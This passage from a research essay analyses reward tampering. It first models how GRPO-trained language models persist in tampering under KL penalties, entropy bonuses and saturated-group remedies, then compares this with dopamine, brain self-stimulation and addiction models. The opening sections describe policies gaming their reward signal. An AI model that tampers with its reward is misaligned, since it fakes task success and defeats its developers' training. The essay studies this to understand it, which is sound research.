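Whether the KL penalty would reduce tampering depends on how much more reward tampering gets than honest output. Dymetman gives the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β is the penalty coefficient, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the original model tampers once in 1,000 outputs, tampering scores 1, and every honest output scores 0.7. With β = 0.1, the best policy tampers about 2% of the time. With β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*,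 it tampers 64% of the time, and with β = 0.001 it tampers practically always. If honest outputs also score 1, as they would after a full rewrite of the reward, the best policy tampers once in 1,000 outputs at any positive β.

These figures use raw rewards. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, which gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty. In Mroueh's analysis of GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, if the success rate converges, it always ends up above the reference model's, and a success rate of 1 is almost always a possible fixed point. Rad and colleagues reach a compatible result for bad outputs that are rewarded more often than good ones. A KL penalty keeps the bad outputs from taking over completely, but their share gets arbitrarily close to 1 if the penalty's coefficient β is small enough.

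The penalty also discourages tampering only while the reference model rarely tampers. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference to the current policy, and *ARMOR* (2026) resets it to the best model so far. If the new reference already tampers 99% of the time, the penalty holds tampering at 99% even after a rewrite has given honest work the same reward. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and Rad and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

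### Entropy bonuses and other tasks

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that it is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every output the same probability. The bonus therefore encourages variety regardless of whether the outputs are honest. With a coefficient of 0.1 and the same rewards of 1 for tampered outputs and 0.7 for honest ones, each tampered output ends up e³, or about 20, times as likely as each honest one. The policy would produce honest outputs more often than tampered ones only if there were more than about 20 possible honest outputs for every tampered one.

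The bonus also keeps some probability on every output, so the policy continues to sample deviations from tampering. If those deviations score less, they create the mixed groups that push the policy back towards tampering. After a full rewrite, they score the same as tampering, so nothing opposes the bonus and the policy spreads its probability more evenly across outputs. A language model would then produce increasingly random text rather than return to the task.

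Without a bonus, saturation may preserve whatever variety is left. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the loss of variety during training mainly to tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) with positive advantages. A saturated group has no such tokens, so this loss should also stop.

Training on other tasks can change tampering because all tasks share the same weights. Razin and colleagues point out that prompts whose rewards vary little contribute almost nothing to a batch's update compared with the other prompts, even when the optimizer rescales the gradient. The other prompts therefore determine how the weights change. *DeepSeekMath* reports an example of the possible damage from pretraining, not reinforcement learning. A small model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 25.0% to 12.2% after further training on maths alone,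 while a model trained on code and maths together scored 29.3%.

By analogy, tampering could fade if developers remove the exploitable task from training. If the task stays in, drift away from tampering produces groups with both tampering and honest attempts, and training on these groups restores tampering as long as honest work scores less. A shortcut learned on one task can also spread to others. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training on a single problem that rewarded a bare answer cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 and lowered accuracy on several other maths benchmarks. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so a policy that tampers keeps that tendency.

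### Methods that put the signal back

Developers see saturated groups as wasted computation, and their remedies would affect tampering in different ways. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has groups with mixed rewards. If a policy nearly always tampers, the groups it keeps are those in which some output did not tamper, so training pushes the policy back toward tampering more often. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, instead skip prompts that are likely to be uninformative, because they found that uninformative prompts tend to remain so in the following epochs. Skipping a saturated prompt would leave tampering on it neither reinforced nor corrected, except through training on other prompts.

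Some methods directly reinforce behaviour that always earns the maximum reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every success an advantage of +1, even in a group with no failures. Le and colleagues also give all-correct groups positive advantages, in proportion to how uncertain the model was about each token, so the reinforcement weakens as the model becomes more certain. Under either method, a group of eight tampered outputs would make tampering even more likely.

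More reinforcement does not always help, though. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added two imaginary outputs with zero reward to each all-correct group, which gives all eight real outputs an advantage of +0.5. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 35.8 before training to 32.9, whereas ordinary GRPO raised it to 38.7. Replacing two of the eight outputs with wrong solutions that the model wrote on request raised it to 41.2. On a task where tampering earns the maximum, the low-scoring replacements could well be honest attempts, and the method would then train the model against them.

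## What dopamine recordings and brain self-stimulation show about habituation

In both TD and policy-gradient learners, the learning signal can disappear while the tampering continues. In animals, certain midbrain neurons respond to reward much as a prediction error would. They release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in brain areas involved in motivation and choice, and they stop responding to a reward that the animal has learned to expect. This doesn't show that the animal is bored with the reward, or that an agent in control of its own reward would get bored.

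### The response moves from the reward to the cue

In *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*, Schultz and Mirenowicz (1994) recorded single neurons in two monkeys. Three quarters of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when a drop of liquid arrived unannounced. The same neurons responded to the liquid while the monkeys were learning to react to a sound. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the sound instead of the liquid.

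The results are less clear-cut in harder tasks. In *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993) trained two monkeys on three tasks of increasing difficulty. One light showed which of two levers to touch, another gave the signal to move, and a correct touch brought apple juice half a second later. During learning, 25% of 76 neurons responded to the juice. Once performance was stable, only 9% of 163 did. The share responding to the first light fell by a smaller proportion, from 56% to 44%, and the share responding to the second rose slightly, from 36% to 40%.

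Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected these findings to the TD error. They also showed that when a trained monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice, the neuron's firing drops below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing in the room marked that moment, which came more than a second after the light, so the signal must reflect when the monkey expected the juice.

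A TD learner produces the same pattern. Suppose a light comes on at rare, unpredictable moments and a reward of 1 follows one step later. With γ = 0.9, a trained learner gives the light a value of 1 and the wait before it a value close to 0. The prediction error δ is then:

- 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 when the light comes on
- 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the reward arrives
- 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if the reward doesn't arrive

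The error at the reward has disappeared, but a positive error still occurs at the light on every trial. All the errors disappear only if the agent can fully predict the reward, as in the lever room, where it is always in front of its lever. An agent that got access to the lever at unpredictable times would have a positive error each time it got access, even after thousands of presses.

In monkeys, the response to the cue can fade too. Schultz and colleagues mention that it had shrunk strongly after prolonged training in an earlier, simpler task, possibly because the monkeys had learned to anticipate the cue light itself. That would shrink the prediction error at the light in the same way.

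In a later review, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz (2010) concluded that if dopamine bursts reinforce behaviour, then only increasing rewards can keep reinforcing it, which may be one reason "why we always need more reward". The claim about reinforcement is true of a TD learner, but as in the lever room, a value that has stopped rising doesn't fall. To need more and more reward, the agent would have to value a reward less as it became familiar, and the TD update contains no such step.

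The monkey experiments don't support the inference either. The monkeys kept reaching for the lever after their dopamine neurons had largely stopped responding to the juice. The recordings can't show whether the monkeys enjoyed the juice less, since a drop that leaves these neurons at their resting rate might taste as good as the first one.

Schultz's review also describes an experiment in which a picture signaled that one of two equally likely amounts of juice would follow. The larger amount produced the same dopamine burst whether the two amounts were small or ten times as large. The response was roughly the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the amounts on offer, much like an advantage in GRPO. If this holds for seized rewards, an animal that knew the range of its rewards would not get a burst ten times as strong from a lever that delivered ten times as much reward.

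### Blocking

Blocking experiments test whether an animal needs a prediction error to learn that a cue predicts reward, or whether repeatedly pairing the cue with reward is enough. In the classic example, which Schultz and colleagues describe, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows as before. The rat still expects food after the light but learns nothing about the sound, even though food has followed the sound every time.

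TD learning with shared weights explains this if the learner adds up the values of all the cues present. If the light has a value of 1 and the sound has a value of 0, the pair predicts a reward of 1. When a reward of 1 arrives, the error is 0, so the sound's value stays at 0. If neither cue had predicted the reward, the error would have been 1, and both would have gained value.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, ran this test on monkeys while recording from dopamine neurons. First, juice followed picture A but not picture B. Then the monkeys saw a new picture, X, together with A, and another, Y, together with B, and juice followed both pairs equally often. Finally, the experimenters showed X and Y each on its own.

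| | X (shown with A) | Y (shown with B) |
|---|---|---|
| Was the juice already predicted? | Yes | No |
| Median licking when shown alone | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Neurons that responded to this picture only, out of 85 | 0 | 39 |
| Neurons that dipped when no juice followed, out of 85 | 1 | 30 |

The monkeys had looked at X, so they hadn't missed it. Sixteen neurons responded to both pictures, but 13 of them had also responded to B before it was paired with juice, and Waelti and colleagues suspect that these neurons were reacting to the pictures' similarity. As expected, early in the second stage the juice activated 19 of 38 neurons after B and Y but only 9 of 38 after A and X.

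The monkeys kept licking in anticipation whenever they saw A and X together. The absence of a prediction error kept them from learning about X, but it didn't stop them from wanting the juice. A Q-learner at its fixed point likewise stops updating its values but keeps acting on them.

These recordings show only a correlation. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment that tested causation using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The experimenters activated rats' dopamine neurons just as food arrived after a familiar cue and a new one, when there should have been no prediction error. The rats later responded more to the new cue, which blocking would normally have prevented. In a second experiment, briefly silencing the neurons during an expected reward made rats respond less to the cues that had predicted it.

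A rival explanation of blocking is that the animal learns about the new cue but doesn't act on it because the old cue is so much stronger. In some experiments, weakening the old cue brought out a response to the new one. Nasser and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation contradictory and take the optogenetic result as support for an effect on learning. If a burst of dopamine during training had affected only performance, it would be odd for it to change behavior in a later test without stimulation.

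Blocking could also make tampering harder to eliminate. If a lever already predicts the whole reward, a learner that sums the predictions from its cues won't credit the reward to anything else that happens at the same time, including a task it has just finished.

### Animals that control the stimulation

Self-stimulation experiments are the closest biological match to tampering because the animal controls the reward, whereas in the recordings the experimenter controls the juice.

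Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area...*, implanted electrodes in rats and let them press a lever for a brief current. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent 75% to 92% of the test time responding. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched off the current, the rat practically stopped pressing. Responding therefore continued while the lever worked, and it ended far sooner after the current was cut than in the lever room, where the agent pressed a lever that no longer worked 230 times before stopping.

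The 1954 experiment didn't make rats choose between stimulation and food or sex, although popular retellings say they ignored both until they starved. Schultz and colleagues also write that rats "often choose" stimulation over both. *Effects of the Availability of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation on Bar Pressing for Food Under Conditions of Deprivation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) fits the starvation story better. Its rats could get food for only about an hour a day, and during that hour a second lever offered stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, chose stimulation so persistently that they would have starved, while rats with septal electrodes kept eating.

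The time limit matters. In *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) left both food and stimulation available around the clock. Their rats pressed at a high rate for weeks, which counts as sustained tampering, but they also ate and slept. The lever-room agent has no needs beyond its reward number, so it has no comparable reason to take breaks.

In *Satiation Effects in Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) found that rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes in parts of the forebrain slowed down well before that. Something like satiation therefore does occur, but it depends on where the electrode is. If successful prediction alone caused the slowing, the hypothalamic rats should also have slowed down before exhaustion, since their lever was just as predictable.

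The most direct comparison of dopamine release with lever pressing comes from Garris, Kilpatrick and colleagues (1999), in *Dissociation of Dopamine Release in the Nucleus Accumbens from Intracranial Self-Stimulation*. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons. Rats learned to press only if the electrode could trigger dopamine release there. Dopamine always rose when the experimenter delivered the current, but it rarely rose when trained rats delivered the current themselves, even though they kept pressing. If dopamine release stands for δ, the TD algebra predicts this result for a lever that keeps delivering reward. The match is imperfect because the current excites the dopamine cells directly, and it isn't obvious why a prediction should cancel that effect.

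The best-known human case did involve escalation. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current.

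The stimulation never brought orgasm, and the patient's compulsive use came with anxiety attacks and long periods of inactivity. At times she begged her family to limit her access, then soon demanded the device back. She may have tried to increase the current because the old level had stopped satisfying her, or simply because a stronger current was better and she could try to get it, like the agent with a second lever. We can't distinguish these explanations from a single case, and her chronic pain gave her a further reason to use the device.

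Electrodes excite whatever lies near their tips, but optogenetics can target dopamine neurons specifically. In *Stochastic Synaptic Plasticity Underlying Compulsion in a Model of Addiction*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2018) used it to let mice stimulate these neurons by pressing a lever, which the mice readily learned to do. When pressing also brought electric shocks, about 60% of the mice kept pressing and the rest mostly stopped. The mice that kept pressing had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate outcomes, to the dorsal striatum, which is involved in habits and action.

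A simple TD learner can account for either response. Because the lever's margin over work is 9, the agent in the lever room would keep pressing if each shock subtracted 8 from its reward, but not if each subtracted 10. This simple model doesn't explain why mice with much the same training split into two groups. It is also complicated to treat these mice as reward tamperers, because if dopamine neurons carry δ, the mice controlled the prediction error rather than the reward used to compute it.

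### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. By this distinction, a rat that presses a lever thousands of times does not necessarily enjoy the result. They argue that dopamine contributes mainly to wanting.

Researchers estimate how much a rat likes a taste from its facial reactions. A rat licks its lips at sugar and gapes at something bitter. Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' forebrains. The rats no longer ate on their own, but their faces reacted to sugar as before. Berridge and Valenstein had earlier found, in *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?* (1991), that stimulating this brain region made rats eat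 more. The rats showed no more signs of enjoying sugar, and if anything showed more signs of disliking it.

This evidence is limited because facial reactions are a proxy for a feeling that nobody can observe in a rat. But if the distinction is right, we can infer little about pleasure from persistence. The woman with the thalamic electrode could plead to have it taken away and then demand it back without contradiction. The pleasure could also fade while the behaviour continued or even escalated. The same could happen with drugs that raise dopamine directly.

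A learned value in TD is closer to wanting than to liking, because it determines what the agent chooses and the update has no term for liking. So the claim that an agent would get tired of the pleasure doesn't apply to a TD agent unless its designers build in something that fades and connect it to the agent's choices.

### Does dopamine encode a prediction error?

The analogy so far depends on dopamine bursts being TD errors, or close to them. This has been the dominant view since the 1990s, but it now faces serious opposition.

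Some critics accept that dopamine signals an error but deny that the error is only about value. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. Animals formed two kinds of association with the cue, one that promoted responding and one that inhibited it. Suppressing dopamine neurons between reward and cue abolished both, which suggests that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events follow which. The cues became linked to the later events without acquiring value of their own.

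Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error account. In their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), an animal that receives a reward looks back at what came before and learns which cues precede rewards more often than chance would explain. The model treats dopamine as a signal that an event's causes are worth learning.

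Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories predict different results. In the first, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A TD error should be largest at the start and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every animal and then stayed high. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the researchers ruled out the explanation that the mice were only slowly learning that sugar is good.

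Another test permanently extended the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. This should have lowered the tone's discounted value, and the mice did adjust their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly. After the sugar stopped coming altogether, the tone kept triggering dopamine well after the mice had stopped licking in response to it. In simulation, the model also reproduces blocking and other classic results that had looked like strong evidence for prediction errors, so those results don't show which theory is right.

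Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, responded with an experiment in which mice learned that water followed an odor 75% of the time. One group then began to get extra water without warning, and another got the same extra water after a different odor. By the backward-looking measure, responses to the original odor should have fallen equally in both groups, because the same fraction of rewards now came without it. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less after the original odor, and their dopamine response to it fell more than the other group's.

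TD learning can explain this difference. If the odor is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth 0.1, the prediction error at the odor is 0.65, ignoring discounting. If unannounced water then raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.35, even though the odor still predicts the same amount of water. When another odor announces the extra water, the value of waiting rises less, so the error falls less.

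This works only if the model includes the time between trials among its states. The simplest TD model leaves it out and predicts no change in either group. TD is hard to refute if its defenders can choose the states after seeing the data. In TD's favour, Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks with TD learning, and the networks developed similar states without anyone specifying them.

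The other evidence is mixed. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that a causal model fitted rats' dopamine better than a standard reinforcement learning model. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, mice could earn rewards except during an 80-second tone, and their dopamine changed sharply when the tone began and ended. The paper's explanation is that dopamine marks informative changes in the availability of reward. But a TD error would also change at those moments, because the tone lowers the value of the situation and its end restores it.

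The newest challenge, from Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, concerns forgetting. They taught mice that either of two tones could bring sugar. One group then heard only the first tone, without sugar, until they stopped licking. A second group had the same unrewarded trials mixed with trials in which the other tone still brought sugar half the time. After both groups had stopped responding to both tones, the sugar was brought back. The first group relearned the first tone within a few trials. The second group relearned it as slowly as if for the first time, and 40% of those mice never relearned it.

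According to the backward-looking account, the sugar drops erased the second group's memory because each drop came without the first tone before it. Suppressing dopamine at those drops preserved the memory, as did leaving the drops out. A third group got the drops only after it had stopped responding to the first tone, more than two days later, and still lost the memory. That last result is hard to explain with models in which the animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop and keeps the old memory for the old context.

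The same paper reports that the mixed trials slowed the loss of licking for the first tone. It attributes this to generalization, meaning that sugar after one tone sustains responding to another. Generalization might also explain why announced water left licking unchanged in Qian and colleagues' mice. As of 2026, neither side accepts the other's account.

### If the challengers are right

The findings on how self-stimulating rats behave would still hold whatever dopamine encodes. So would the algebra of TD learning, because a programmer writes the prediction error δ into the code. But the argument that fading dopamine implies fading interest would be weaker. It already depended on the further claim that a smaller prediction error means a weaker preference. If dopamine responses can also grow as an unpredicted reward becomes familiar, the decline seen in the classic experiments does not hold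 for repeated rewards in general.

The challengers' results would also change what brain evidence implies about the speed of learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so packing more rewards into an hour taught them no more in that hour. In the lever room, 500 presses have the same effect whether they take a minute or a month. An animal that learned as these mice did would learn less from each press if it pressed faster, so it would not reach a settled preference any sooner.

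The largest difference would be in how to undo tampering. If a table-based Q-learner presses a disconnected lever enough times without reward, it loses the lever's learned value and must relearn it if someone reconnects the lever. Rewards from other work don't change that value while the agent isn't using the lever. If animals store which events preceded their rewards, disconnecting the lever would stop the pressing, but they could resume within a few presses of its being reconnected. Erasing their habit would require giving them rewards that the lever didn't produce.

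## Tampering with the prediction error instead of the reward

If dopamine carries the prediction error δ, addictive drugs may change δ directly, much as the mice did when they stimulated their own dopamine neurons. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine, so dopamine rises even when the animal fully expects the drug. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) builds a TD model on this assumption, in which the value of taking the drug rises forever.

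### A surge that learning can't cancel

The model changes one line of TD learning, the prediction error:

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(current) + D, D}

V(current) is the value of the state the agent leaves, V(next) is the value of the state it enters, and R is the reward it gets on arrival. The exponent d is the time the agent spent in the current state, so a longer wait means a heavier discount. D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes chemically. The "max" is the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so δ can never fall below D. The value of the current state then changes by αδ, as usual.

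A drug in this model has an ordinary rewarding effect, R, which the agent learns to predict, and a surge, D, which it can't. In the simulations, R was 1.0 and D was only 0.025. Redish uses R to explain why people take the drug at first and D to explain why they later take it compulsively.

He writes that the equation becomes ordinary TD learning when D is 0. But as written, the equation would still turn every negative error into 0, so the floor must apply only when the agent takes the drug.

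### Why the value runs away

Suppose one action leads straight to the drug and the episode ends there. Let γ be 1, α be 0.1 and the starting value be 0. If the drug added D to the error with no floor, δ would be 1 + 0.025 − V. The value would level off at 1.025, because the learner would treat the surge as a slightly larger reward and learn to expect it.

The floor changes nothing for the first 36 visits. By then V has passed 1, so the ordinary error, 1 − V, is negative. The floor raises δ to 0.025, so every further visit adds 0.0025 to V.

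| Visits | Value with D added but no floor | Value with D and the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.025 | 3.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.025 | 25.9 |

If x is the ordinary TD error, max{x + D, D} equals max{x, 0} + D, so the equation replaces every negative error with zero and then adds D. Removing negative errors doesn't cause a runaway on its own. With a steady reward of 1, the value would still stop at 1, and with a reward of 0 or 2 at random, it would climb to 2 instead of the average of 1. The value grows without limit only when D keeps raising it and no negative error can offset the increase.

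A floor has some biological basis. Redish notes that dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that animals given cocaine or amphetamine learned much less from losses but as much as before from wins. But the value grows without limit only if the floor removes negative errors entirely. If they counted for a tenth of their normal size before the drug added D, the value would settle at 1 + 0.025/0.1 = 1.25. At a hundredth, it would settle at 3.5.

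### What the simulated agent does

The simulated agent chooses actions in proportion to the values they lead to, so it doesn't always take the best option. Redish let it choose between the drug and a competing reward of varying size. A larger competing reward made the agent choose the drug less often, but the effect was weaker between choices 750 and 1,000 than between choices 250 and 500.

In the one-step case, the agent chooses the drug 25% of the time when the drug's value is 1 and the competing reward is 3. After 1,000 doses, the drug's value is 3.41 and the agent chooses it 53% of the time. After 10,000 doses, the agent chooses it 90% of the time. The agent therefore escalates by tampering more often, although every dose is the same size.

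The Q-learner with two levers also escalated, but it moved to a lever that gave more observed reward. Here, the agent ends up preferring the drug, which gives 1, to the alternative, which gives 3. A table-based learner can still rank its options correctly by observed reward when the reward is tampered with, but this kind of tampering with δ eventually makes the ranking wrong.

The agent also becomes less sensitive to cost. In the simulations, each increase of 0.1 in cost reduced choices of natural rewards by about 15% of their cost-free number, but reduced choices of the drug by only about 8%. A fixed cost matters less as the drug's value grows. Redish uses this to explain why paying people to stay off cocaine only partly works, and predicts that such payments will work best early in the transition to addiction.

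The third prediction is that dopamine rises at both the cue and the drug, because a positive δ appears at the cue, as it does with an ordinary reward, but also remains at the drug. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which rats had learned that a light and sound signalled cocaine, and dopamine rose at both the signal and the cocaine. He later added, in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), that the two surges occurred in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. *Disordered gambling* describes the human evidence as "more equivocal". The double surge is fairly weak evidence for the runaway, since any theory in which cocaine raises dopamine chemically would predict a surge at the cocaine.

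The runaway value is also easy to undo, at least in the model. If the drug stops and ordinary TD learning resumes, each unrewarded visit removes a tenth of the remaining value, so a value of 25.9, built up over 10,000 doses, falls below 1 after 31 visits. *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards* also finds, in a different modified TD model, that enlarging the error inflates learned values and so slows extinction. Redish concedes that simple decay is a poor model of real extinction, because animals can resume a behaviour they seemed to have lost.

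### Tolerance limits the value but not the preference

Redish called it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without bound. The body compensates for repeated doses of cocaine, which probably limits the drug's effect. As one way to model this, he multiplied every R and every D by an effectiveness factor of 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of doses so far. All values then stayed finite, and the simulations otherwise behaved much as before.

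In the one-step case, the drug's value levels off at about 1.0. But the factor also shrinks natural rewards, and their values can fall because they have no floor. If the agent keeps sampling a competing reward whose value starts at 3, that value falls below the drug's after about 120 doses. Without tolerance, the drug's value would take 836 doses to overtake it. Tolerance therefore keeps the values finite but can make the agent prefer the drug sooner.

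This result depends on tolerance affecting all rewards equally. If tolerance shrank D alone, by 1% per dose, the surges could add at most 0.25 to the value in total, and the drug would never overtake a reward of 3.

### Two tests that went against the model

A learner whose δ never falls to zero should not show blocking. Even if a tone already predicts cocaine, the surge should still teach the animal about a light that comes on with the tone. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2007 test of this by Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler. One group of rats gave themselves cocaine with a tone, and another group with no signal. Both groups then got cocaine with the tone and a light. The light became rewarding only for the rats that hadn't already learned about the tone, so the tone had blocked learning about the light in the other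 group.

The second test used a smaller dose than the rats expected. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and let the rats press the other for smaller doses. In the one-step case with the floor, the value would be 3.41 after 1,000 doses, and halving both R and D at that point would slow its growth from 0.0025 to 0.00125 per visit but not stop it. Without the floor, the value would fall to about 0.51. The rats' behaviour fitted a fall in value, which means they could learn from a disappointing dose.

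Redish accepts that both results contradict his model but suggests that the model may apply only to a minority of animals. He cites a 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues in which all the rats showed blocking with food and most showed it with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed no blocking with it, as the model predicts for an animal with an uncancelled surge. A general learning problem in those rats is unlikely, because they showed normal blocking with food.

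But if this defence is right and most animals can cancel the surge, raising dopamine with a drug isn't enough to cause a runaway, and the model needs an explanation of what is different about the animals that can't. Results from nicotine also may not apply to cocaine, and Redish says it is unknown whether the rats that choose cocaine over a sweet drink are the same ones that fail to show blocking.

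### A baseline that catches up with the drug

Dezfouli and colleagues kept the surge but gave the learner a way to cancel it. Their model uses average-reward TD learning, which doesn't discount future rewards but compares each reward with a running average, R̄:

δ = r + V(next) − Q − R̄

Q is the value of the action the agent just took. R̄ is a running average of reward, which moves a small fraction of the way towards the latest reward after each action. A value now measures how much better than average an action is, and the agent loses R̄ for each step it waits, because it could have been earning that much.

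In the lever room, an agent that always presses has an R̄ of about 10. After subtracting R̄, another press gives 10 − 10 = 0 and a shift of work gives 1 − 10 = −9. Pressing is still better by 9, the same margin as under discounting, so the rise in R̄ to match the reward doesn't make the agent leave.

For cocaine, Dezfouli and colleagues put R̄ outside the floor:

δ = max{r + V(next) − Q + D, D} − R̄

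The average reward, R̄, counts the drug-induced surge, D, as part of the reward, so R̄ can rise until it cancels D. In the simulations, D was 15, the drug's ordinary reward averaged 2, and each action moved R̄ 0.5% of the way toward the reward received, including the surge. If pressing a lever for the drug always leads back to the same state, the first press gives an error of 17, and the error halves about every 139 presses.

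They also added a term that raises the baseline above the true average. Each dose moves the term slowly up towards a maximum of 2, and each natural reward moves it back towards 0. The term represents Ahmed and Koob's finding that rats needed more and more stimulation to register a reward after long daily access to cocaine, but not after short access. In the simulations, the drug's value rose for many doses, levelled off and then declined.

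In this model, compulsion can develop without the drug's value growing indefinitely. The simulated agent could freeze, for a reward of −2, or press a lever that delivered a shock worth −200 and then either a natural reward or the drug. The shock always suppressed pressing for the natural reward, but it suppressed pressing for the drug only at first. After prolonged use, the drug's value had grown large enough to outweigh the shock. This happens only if the drug's effects are large, because they determine the ceiling on its value.

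The model also reproduces blocking. Once the baseline has caught up, a predicted dose produces almost no error, so the agent learns little about a new cue. After training with a tone, the simulated agent showed no interest in a lever that turned on a light, the new cue. A dose less rewarding than predicted produces a negative error, consistent with the later result from Marks and colleagues.

The raised baseline affects choices unrelated to the drug. Dezfouli and colleagues offered the agent a reward of 1 after one step or 15 after seven. Because the agent subtracts the baseline at each step, the larger reward is better only while the baseline is below (15 − 1)/(7 − 1), or about 2.3. An agent that always waits earns about 2.1 per step, so even a small artificial increase can make the quick reward look better. In the simulations, agents with more past drug use chose the larger reward less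 often.

If the floor is kept and the shock comes after the drug instead of before it, the shock's negative value enters through V(next), inside the braces, and the floor discards it. The agent would then take the drug however severe the shock was, even if it were new to the drug. Dezfouli and colleagues call this prediction questionable and suggest either a softer rule than "max" or a separate pathway by which punishment reaches the drug's value. Redish's original equation has the same problem.

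### Most rats prefer sweet water

A drug whose value grows with every dose should eventually become more valuable than any alternative whose value is fixed. Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, gave rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty a choice between an intravenous dose of cocaine and water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. Across five years of experiments in the same laboratory, only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine.

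Rats strongly preferred sweet water to cocaine, becoming indifferent only when sweet water required about eight times as many lever presses. Past cocaine use made little difference, and even among the heaviest users, fewer than 15% preferred cocaine. The average preference for sweet water weakened slightly with heavier use, in the direction the runaway model predicts, but never came close to reversing.

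The same rats had worked harder for cocaine when each reward was available separately and the number of lever presses required rose after each one. The most presses they would make for a dose of cocaine was twice the most they would make for sweet water. Redish suggests that the two procedures engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. Cantin and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that cocaine builds up in the body and makes rats press more. When they added a ten-minute pause after each reward, the maximum for cocaine fell to the level for sweet water. When both levers stopped delivering anything, a separate group of rats that had each taken about 1,300 doses of cocaine pressed the sweet-water lever more.

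The minority of rats that preferred cocaine might still fit the runaway model. Three of them kept choosing it even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar. But this is a small sample, and their persistent preference could equally reflect a high but finite value, of the kind Dezfouli and colleagues propose, rather than one that is still rising.

### Dopamine neurons after opioids

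*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested for runaway learning by recording how individual dopamine neurons responded to a cue for a drug and a cue for a natural reward. If the drug causes a prediction error that learning can't cancel, the drug cue should come to excite these neurons more than the natural reward cue does.

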